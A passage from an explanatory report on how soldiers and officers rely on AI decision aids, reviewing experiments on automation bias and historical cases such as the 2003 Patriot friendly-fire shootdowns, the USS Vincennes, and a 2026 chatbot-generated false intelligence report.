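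The height of the curve also does not show who relied on the AI well, because switches from a wrong answer to a right one count the same as the reverse. The advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it was wrong, and the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other one. Participants could not know this, so no particular rate of switching was correct.

In a smaller analysis of people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at whether switches prompted by the AI went in the right direction. About half of the switches were right among people with little AI background, no better than guessing, but nearly 70 per cent were right among those with the most. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose when to follow it, even if it hardly changes how often they do.

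### The same aircraft at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets, who will become army lieutenants when they graduate, were taking a compulsory international relations course and earned a tiny amount of course credit for participating. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

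The cadets switched less often than the public, both with an AI adviser and with a human one. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, but whether it was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The young civilians hardly reacted to either the testing or the type of adviser. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of justified confidence. It was a sensible response to the information they had, but the well-tested adviser was no more accurate. The experiment therefore shows that cadets respond to what they hear about an aid, not that they can tell a good aid from a bad one. The same habit might mislead a lieutenant whose instructor praises a poorly tested tablet.

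The exact switching rates are uncertain because Kahn and colleagues report two sets of figures without explaining the discrepancy. Their analysis gives overall rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, but their summary tables give about 14 and 23 per cent. Cadets switched roughly 40 per cent less often than the public in both sets, so this comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves.

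The researchers tested whether people made mistakes by following the AI using only the five easier aircraft, where a careful participant could check the advice against the guide. They defined automation bias as switching to wrong advice and algorithm aversion as not switching to right advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
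| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first three rows support the conclusion that cadets resist bad advice better than civilians. They also seem to show that cadets turn down good advice just as often as civilians do, and that both groups turn down good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, but these two conclusions don't hold up.

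### What the percentages are percentages of

Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their analysis seems to include every easier trial with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier aircraft, and in four of the nine conditions the AI gave right or wrong advice at random. That should produce about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the analysis has 516. For the public, the expected number is 1,560 and the analysis has 1,592. With two possible answers and random advice, the AI would contradict the first answer only about half the time, so keeping only those trials should leave roughly 260 for the cadets and 780 for the public.

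The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often people follow wrong advice, because the advice was right in about half the trials in the denominator. Halving the denominators gives 20 in 258 for the cadets and 143 in 796 for the public, or about 8 and 18 per cent. These are close to the predicted rates in the last row of the table, which come from a separate analysis of 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. In that analysis, the cadets still followed the AI less after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. Their odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times the public's, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 0.8. The range is fairly wide because only 20 cadet trials ended in this error.

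Even the figures of 8 and 18 per cent are not over-reliance rates, because they include trials in which a wrong first answer already agreed with the AI. The number of right first answers in these trials is not reported, but practice scores allow a rough estimate. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, and the young civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were as accurate, cadets abandoned a right answer about 10 per cent of the time and civilians about 35 per cent. The cadets still do better after this correction, and their advantage may well be larger than the headline figures suggest.

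The figures for rejecting right advice are much less reliable, because a cadet who had identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would count as rejecting the advice. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had right advice, the 229 recorded "rejections" would mean that cadets turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten. But judging by the practice scores, cadets would have already had the right answer in some 200 of those 258 trials, so most of the "rejections" were probably agreement. The true rate could be higher or lower for cadets than for civilians, and the similarity between the recorded rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent doesn't show which.

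Kahn and colleagues partly recognise the problem. They call their measure of aversion a behavioural proxy and say that it cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. But they also present it as evidence that people are more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The measure cannot support that claim unless the trials in which the participant and the AI agreed are excluded.

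### Why the cadets may have done better

The practice scores suggest that the cadets had an advantage because they were better at identifying the aircraft. The average young civilian scored hardly above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with an answer when an adviser that may know more disagrees. The cadets could mostly tell the aircraft apart, so they had more reason to keep their own answers. Their skill may also explain why they reacted to the adviser's testing, since the civilians with perfect practice scores in the original survey did so too.

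Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. That counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because a score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill, and adjusting for it removes only part of skill's effect. The cadets may also have taken the task more seriously, because they expect to use such equipment and their own instructors had invited them to take part.

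The civilians were also surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had used chatbots that write fluently but make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because the aircraft in the test had not changed and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also theorize that familiarity with AI alters how people rely on it, and they accept that some of the cadets' greater exposure to AI is due to the later date. The civilians came from nine countries, and the analysis did not adjust for nationality. A fairer study would test American students and West Point cadets on the same aircraft in the same month. Even that would not show whether West Point's training or its selection of applicants caused any difference.

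The test also left out much of what makes it hard for a platoon leader to judge how far to rely on AI. Nobody was in danger, and a wrong answer harmed no one. The test asked the cadets about every aircraft, so they could not overlook an enemy because the software had failed to flag it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. The results therefore don't show whether a platoon leader would neglect to search a treeline that the software hadn't flagged.

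The survey took a typical cadet 12 minutes, too short for complacency to develop. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

A decision aid that labels live video for a gunner resembles the platoon leader's tablet more closely than a survey about aircraft does. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers with this kind of aid at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee controlled a simulated remote weapon that protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger approached carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The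 trainees could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Labels in the style of object-recognition software were correct in some clips, incorrect in others and absent from the rest.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. Trainees did much worse, though, when the stranger carried a camera than when the stranger carried a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper video trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time for the rifle and 29 per cent for the camera, which suggests that most trainees shot the person with the camera.

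Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees trusted their own eyes and that the labels had neither good nor bad effects. The camera result makes this less reassuring, because the trainees' eyes were misleading them and correct labels did not detectably help. In the clips with a gun or a phone, the estimates imply that about 95 per cent of decisions in the sharper video were correct. Wrong labels could have done harm there, but the researchers detected none. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

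The trainees knew from the start that the labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some of them to ignore the labels entirely. A warning like the one Vicente and Matute tested may discourage people from using good labels as well as bad ones, though the Australian experiment had no unwarned group for comparison. The trainees also had no chance to learn how accurate the labels were, so they had little reason to trust them over what they saw.

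Experienced people can also be stubborn in other settings. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams, and recorded each team's answer before and after it saw suggestions from two AI systems. Teams failed to use a correct suggestion (3.9 per cent) more often than the AI misled them (1.7 per cent). But when one system agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt the other's correct suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time, and strong teams were particularly prone to this. Quiz players are very different from soldiers, but a sergeant who shares the platoon leader's mistaken first impression might have the same effect as the AI system that agreed with the team, making the leader unlikely to accept a correct label from the decision aid.

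### Approving a strike

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the largest experimental study of military personnel. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

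Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will rubber-stamp an AI's targets. The result matters because the participants belonged to a military that has used such systems in war. But their preference for a human source does not show that they rejected good advice. Whether the preference was a mistake depends on how accurate each source was, and the strikes were hypothetical, so there was no correct decision to compare theirs with. An officer who demands better evidence before a strike that will kill many civilians may simply be weighing the harm a false alarm would cause.

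A comparison of two sources also does not show how people would respond to a wrong recommendation when contrary evidence was readily available. Someone could trust analysts more than software and still scrutinize both too little. The gap closed when participants saw more detail, which suggests that some of them objected less to the AI than to the lack of reasons for its recommendation. The task resembles work in a targeting headquarters more than work in a platoon, and Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

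### What officers say about AI

Much of the other research on military personnel measures their attitudes to AI without giving them any advice to follow. The West Point study did both, and participants' attitudes poorly predicted their behaviour. Cadets were more likely than the young civilians to find AI exciting and expect benefits from it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. Among civilians, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by seven points. Cadets scored slightly higher on the overall trust index (0.61 compared with 0.59), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often. After the researchers controlled for other variables, the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

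A 2024 study by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow had already surveyed US cadets about AI in future wars. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, the cadets were optimistic about AI's possibilities but conservative about how the military should use and oversee it. That fits the cadets' answers about danger and accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a cadet with these views would check a label with ten seconds left to decide.

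In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) also studied much more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, using a conjoint experiment in October 2023. In this kind of experiment, people rate descriptions whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer rated nine versions of a new AI technology in a large war. The versions differed in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it.

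On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control or international regulation applied. Lushenko argues that these results disprove earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The survey shows that officers distinguish between kinds of AI when asked to, but it did not test whether they defer uncritically. People defer to a particular recommendation, often when they are busy, and these officers were given no recommendation.

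The title refers to the war room, and Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the question the officers read was about US Army forces adopting a new AI technology against an equal adversary on the ground, in the air or in space. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), a commentary that seems to describe the same survey, presents troops as partners of machines and reports that service members question the merits of such teams. The averages above the neutral point suggest cautious acceptance instead. Neither description makes the results direct evidence about a battalion staff using a planning aid.

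Surveys can still reveal what soldiers worry about. Lushenko cites Macdonald and Schneider, who found in 2019 that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. If this preference extends to decision aids, soldiers may trust them least in the most urgent situations. The confidence thresholds that soldiers gave the Picatinny researchers were also self-reported, and nobody has tested whether the soldiers would keep to them in combat.

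### Rank, education and knowledge of AI

An army could not use these results to pick its most careful users. Lushenko found only limited differences by rank, and his sample was made up of senior officers, mostly aged 36 to 55. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, switching after AI advice rose by about 0.7 percentage points with each step up a six-level education scale, but this does not show whether the extra switches were right. Knowledge of AI had the curved relation to switching, but in the West Point analysis it did not predict who would follow wrong advice. A battalion commander should therefore be wary of giving the planning aid to the captain who knows most about AI and assuming that captain will catch its mistakes.

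Sergeants are almost absent from this research, although they train most of the soldiers who will use the aids. Kahn and colleagues call for repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers, who may be more or less prone to these errors than cadets. The existing results suggest that a sergeant with 15 years' experience identifying vehicles might keep to a correct judgement when the tablet is wrong, as the cadets usually did, but might also dismiss the tablet when it correctly labels a camera that he has taken for a rifle.

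## What do real military failures show about misplaced trust?

The clearest known case of over-trust in tactical units occurred in Iraq in 2003, when US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot missiles after the Army had trained them to trust the system's software. That trust was Army policy more than a failing of the crews. Other famous cases are less clear examples of over-trust in a machine. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner largely because they believed one another, although their computer had correct data about it. In 2026 a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, but most of the people who acted on it may not have known that a chatbot was involved.

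The Patriot and Vincennes cases involved tactical crews who had minutes or less to decide. The cases of the Chinese ship, the strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and Israel's use of the Lavender system mainly involved analysts and targeting staffs in higher headquarters, so they are weaker evidence about a platoon or a battery.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the objects the radar finds. The software classifies each object as, for example, an aircraft or a missile. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise every shot, so the software works as a decision aid. In automatic mode, the software goes beyond a decision aid and fires unless a person stops it, but the crew still has to judge whether the classification is right.

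On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such missiles. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to a British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. They fired, killing both people aboard the Tornado. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

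The third incident came about a week later, after commanders had tried to make the system safer. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators' errors, describes the change in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, where they could not fire until somebody made them ready.

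Interference between radars then produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer supervising the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only that they should prepare, but he had forgotten, or had never known, that a ready launcher would fire in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

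The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly why these incidents happened, but it put much of the blame on equipment. The identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which friendly aircraft carry to answer a coded radio signal, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Batteries also received little information from other radars, and some had only a weak link to their own battalion.

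The board's remaining criticism was that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and the Army had "trained" operators "to trust the system's software". That would make sense during a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so few real missiles, even very accurate software would have been wrong in a large share of its missile warnings. Suppose it detected all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would have raised about four false alarms, nearly a third of its missile warnings. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and there would be more false alarms if several batteries saw the same aircraft, as could happen.

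Hawley traces that trust back more than 20 years. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would get in the way. Early studies found the mode unsuitable for Patriot's more crowded airspace, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use it. During the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic and came home convinced that it worked. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but no disaster occurred.

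The Army afterwards used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, and says his arguments for caution had no effect. By 2003, training focused on certifying crews for the duty rotation. Crews practised set drills, and the Army counted a correctly completed drill as proof of skill. These drills rarely taught them to recognise unusual cases in which the software was wrong. Operators also moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

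A crew could spend weeks watching a screen without anything going wrong. The general in charge of air defence training described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says the Army never clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

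Hawley reports that over-reliance on automation was a major contributor to the friendly fire. The Tornado shootdown was not clearly a case of automation bias, though, because the crew that fired may have had no better evidence than the software's classification. They had one minute to decide, a friend-or-foe system that often failed and few other sources of information, so following the software may have been the best they could do. The Army had less excuse, because it had years to study the system's weaknesses and still taught crews to trust it.

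In the F/A-18 case, an Army board of inquiry thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand for the supervising officer. Hawley calls this hindsight, and doubts that the crew ever knew they were shooting at an aircraft. The officer's order was an attempt to keep control of the shot, not an act of trust. He lost control because he misunderstood what the software would do next. More scepticism about the software's classifications would not have saved the pilot unless the officer also knew which mode the batteries were in.

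*Machine Failing* offers another explanation, which puts less weight on trust. It argues that the contractor, Raytheon, developed Patriot in a fixed sequence in which soldiers gave their views only near the end, when changes had become too expensive. An Army study of operators' vigilance ended with a warning against blaming them too much. Raytheon's process explains the poor friend-or-foe equipment well, but it explains less about why the Army taught crews to rely on a system whose faults were familiar from exercises. Both explanations can be true, because a bad design does more harm when nobody expects it to fail.

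The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, responded by forbidding batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so Hawley thinks the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. He adds that Iraq, luckily, fired no more missiles. Within a fortnight, the military had gone from trusting Patriot too much to barely trusting it, though only the excessive trust cost lives.

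### USS Vincennes, 1988

People often cite the Vincennes as the opposite case, in which a crew ignored a computer that was right. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also housed fighters. Seven minutes later the captain fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles towards them. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis recorded the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Operators could read its altitude on small console displays. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers used could show an aircraft's position, course and speed,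 but not its altitude in real time.

The equipment also produced one misleading signal. Early in the flight, an operator detected an identification code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner was not transmitting it. The signal, which did not recur, may have come from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had aimed the interrogation at the airfield and the range setting stayed fixed as the airliner moved away.

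The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be commercial, but nobody else challenged the identification. In the final minute a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and by the end he was yelling. His own display would have shown it climbing. Three others on watch supported him, though investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

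The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said of the men who made them, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on this officer, whom he considered his best. He had already refused the adviser's request to fire at 20 miles because he wanted more evidence. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. At about ten miles, with less than a minute to decide, the captain chose to fire.

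The investigators asked two medical specialists why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. The specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are certain they face an attack may misperceive whatever does not fit that belief. The crew had good reason to expect an attack, since they were already in a battle, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.

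Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, since even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. He also argued that nobody can double-check every report during combat. The defense secretary withdrew the censure.

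Crist's criticism is hard to dismiss, because the check would have taken only a glance. But Crowe is right that a correct altitude would not have proved the aircraft harmless. The captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was flying towards him from a military airfield and not answering his calls. He might have waited longer, and that might have been enough, but the investigation cannot establish that he would have waited.

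*Machine Failing* again focuses on the design. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued fiercely for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to work out the change themselves by comparing readings taken at different times. A later reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Dotterway, suggests a worse problem. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given its old number to a US aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the US aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner.

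If Dotterway is right, some of the crew may have believed the computer but misunderstood which aircraft it was describing. That would reverse the usual lesson of the Vincennes. But her account is a reconstruction, and a simpler possibility is that someone mistook the falling distance for a falling altitude. Neither account explains why the adviser did not look at his own display.

The crew gave too much weight to one signal from their equipment and neglected another, which they trusted their colleagues to have read correctly. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that they distrusted Aegis. The adviser believed the altitude reports because he had worked with the people who made them and found them reliable. Such experience is a good reason to trust a colleague, but it is also why nobody checked the reports. Calling an aid a teammate may encourage soldiers to trust software in the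 same way, even though its past reliability can be a poor guide once conditions change.

The crew's mistake also spread up the chain of command when the ship reported a descending aircraft to its headquarters. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe at first told the public the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. The ship's tapes held the correct data throughout, but the first people to describe the event in Washington had only what the crew believed.

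### Did the Army trust its system more than the Navy did?

Both systems can identify aircraft and missiles, recommend targets, and fire by themselves unless a person intervenes. In 2024, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* used them to argue that an organisation can make its members more or less inclined to trust a machine. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote it, also worked on the West Point experiment.

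According to CSET, the Army had a "bias towards the system". Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the normal way to fight with Patriot, crews trained through rote drills, and success in 1991 had made everyone confident. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the software without question. CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents, the software was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. This probably refers to the Tornado, because Patriot shot down only two aircraft and Hawley describes automatic mode in the F/A-18 case. If so, the crew had to approve the shot, and requiring their approval did not prevent the mistake.

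The Navy had a "bias towards the human". Several qualified sailors helped identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a training manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might not work. The Vincennes still shot down an airliner. CSET concludes that favoring either the human or the machine can fail.

The contrast is useful, but it can't show which habit is safer because too much else differed between the two cases. One service shot down two aircraft during an invasion with tens of thousands of friendly flights, and the other shot down one during a gunfight at sea. The manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier. Under that manual, if time was short and an aircraft gave no correct reply, crews had to assume it was an enemy. Distrust of the equipment would then lead them to shoot, which most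 people who recommend scepticism don't intend.

The official investigation contradicts CSET's further claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". It supplied the altitude, speed and codes, and the crew had to decide what they meant. The difference matters because misreading correct data, unlike algorithm aversion, may have nothing to do with how much anyone trusts the machine.

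The Army's old habit is probably the more relevant warning for a platoon leader with a tablet. Requiring her to approve every target does little if her instructors have rewarded her for approving quickly. Hawley goes further, saying that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. But the Navy's experience suggests that adding people does not help much if they all rely on the same shouted report.

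### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated through the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources, and no official inquiry into the case has become public.

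Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified what the ship was carrying. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report.

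The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials stopped the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's error. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the Pacific answered its questions.

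If CNN's account is accurate, the analyst trusted the chatbot too much. The analyst had the source material and at least some chance to compare it with the answer, but passed on a conclusion that closer reading would not support. The account does not establish whether the analyst checked and missed the error, lacked time, or assumed that someone else would check.

If the officers who received the report made a mistake, it was a different one. They saw a document in a familiar format and probably trusted it as they would any analyst's work. Schuler suggests that the format made a flawed analysis look conventional. People can't adjust their trust in an AI system without knowing that it wrote what they are reading, so training these officers to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had been labelled as AI-written.

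The boarding party had the least chance of catching the error. It was the tactical unit that would have taken the risk, but the evidence was in another headquarters, and its members could hardly have asked to see the manifest. The error was stopped only because someone with access checked the original intelligence instead of rereading the finished report. It is encouraging that someone could do this, but aircraft were already flying by then. CNN also reported that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying what the systems produce.

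### Minab and Lavender

The Minab case shows how easily people suspect AI when other failures may explain an error. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American air campaign against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the town. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Press accounts of the US military's preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data, which still listed the school building as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, as it had once been. The people preparing the strike also reportedly missed an analyst's note about the site.

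Both failures could have happened without anyone trusting an AI system. Old data would also mislead a staff working from paper files, and people overlooked warnings long before they used software. To blame reliance on AI, an investigator would have to show that a system selected the site or confirmed it as a target, and that people accepted this when they could have found out the site was a school. US forces' wide use of AI in the campaign does not establish either point.

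AI could still have contributed indirectly. With Maven's help, US forces struck about 340 targets a day during the campaign. If software lets a headquarters produce targets faster than people can review the targets' records, old data becomes more dangerous even if nobody trusts the software too much. Lowering the staff's trust in AI would not fix that problem, because the cause would be too little time and too few reviewers. Since all of this happened in higher headquarters, it does not show how a tactical crew would have treated the same target.

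The dispute over Lavender is about whether people checked its output at all. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six intelligence officers about the system, which rated Palestinians in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied relying on it in this way, and said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers are right, they were following a practice their superiors had approved, much as the Patriot crews were. The later experiment in which Israeli personnel preferred human sources doesn't settle the dispute, because it used hypothetical strikes and so can't show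 how long anyone spent checking a real target.

### Why accidents cannot give a rate of over-trust

These cases can't show how often people trust machines too much. Even for the Patriot, which has good records of how much it fired, the rate depends on which incidents are counted and what they are divided by. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents among 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, but that includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired. Two losses in 41,000 coalition sorties is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board points out that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and dividing by that number makes the rate smaller still.

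None of these measures how often crews over-trust software, because accident reports leave out the errors that crews caught. Suppose the software misclassified 20 friendly aircraft when crews had the means to notice, and the crews caught 18 of the errors but shot down the other two aircraft. They would have over-relied on the software in 10 per cent of those cases. If it had misclassified only the two aircraft they shot down, the rate would be 100 per cent, but the accident reports would still cover the same two shootdowns.

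Accidents also reveal over-trust only when it ends badly. A crew that approves every target without checking it will have a perfect record as long as the software is right, so nobody will investigate. Too little trust can go unnoticed in a similar way. No Iraqi missile came after the Air Force restricted Patriot, but if one had hit a barracks, the restrictions would have become notorious.

A disaster involving a trusted machine may show nothing about trust. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, as *Machine Failing* recounts, but they had not expected crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The crew had no wrong recommendation to accept and no obvious way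 to track the missile without the radar.

Investigators then have to decide what counts as the cause, and the answer depends partly on where they look. According to *Machine Failing*, the official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that developed Aegis. *Machine Failing* itself sets out to show that software development is important, and concludes that it was in every case. Hawley had warned about over-trust for a decade before the Patriot shootings, so he was likely to recognise it afterwards. All of them may be partly right, but a count of accidents "caused by over-trust" would depend on who investigated.

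The cases are better evidence of how trust goes wrong than of how often it does. Hawley writes that specialists can predict very well what kinds of error people will make with automation, but can predict only weakly when and how often they will make them. He also reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later Patriot tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for. Such tests could show how often trust goes wrong, which the accident reports do not, because the organisers know every time the software is wrong, including when a crew catches it.

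## How do leaders shape a unit's reliance on AI?

The Patriot crews learned from drills and instructors to trust their software, and a new operator could pick up the habit by doing what everyone else did. A unit's reliance culture is its shared habits and expectations about when to follow, check, challenge or ignore an aid. Two companies with identical tablets can have different reliance cultures. A culture can also outlast the people who started it, because soldiers who arrive later assume it is the normal way to work.

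Commanders and sergeants influence how their unit relies on an AI decision aid, whether they mean to or not. They introduce the aid, and others see whether they check it. They decide who may override it, how to respond when somebody makes a mistake, how much time to allow, and what to discuss after an exercise. Psychologists have run experiments on only a few of these. Advice on the rest is mostly the opinion of officers and defence researchers.

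### How one person's trust changes another's

Erengin, Briker and de Jong (2025), in *You, Me, and the AI*, studied how people working with an AI respond to a human teammate's view of it. They drew on social cognitive theory, which holds that people learn much of their behaviour by watching others. They predicted that a person's trust in the AI would depend on how trustworthy the teammate found it and how far the teammate acted on that judgement. They also expected the effect to depend on whether the person trusted the teammate.

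In an online experiment, people with work experience judged how trustworthy an AI without a body was. An observational study examined how participants, who were given incentives, behaved towards an AI with a body. In both studies, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own trust, but this link disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy.

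The experiment is better evidence that a teammate's opinion changes people's minds, but it measured a judgement, not whether anyone followed advice. The second study measured behaviour, but two people may trust a machine equally because both have watched it do well, without either influencing the other. Both were civilian studies of whether trust spreads, and neither measured whether the AI deserved it. A respected colleague can presumably pass on a mistaken opinion as easily as a sound one.

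If the result holds in a platoon, a sergeant the soldiers respect may influence their trust in AI more than a general's speech about it, and a lieutenant they think has poor judgment may have no influence at all. But the result is about colleagues and may not apply to superiors, because soldiers might copy how a superior they distrust uses AI if he writes their evaluations.

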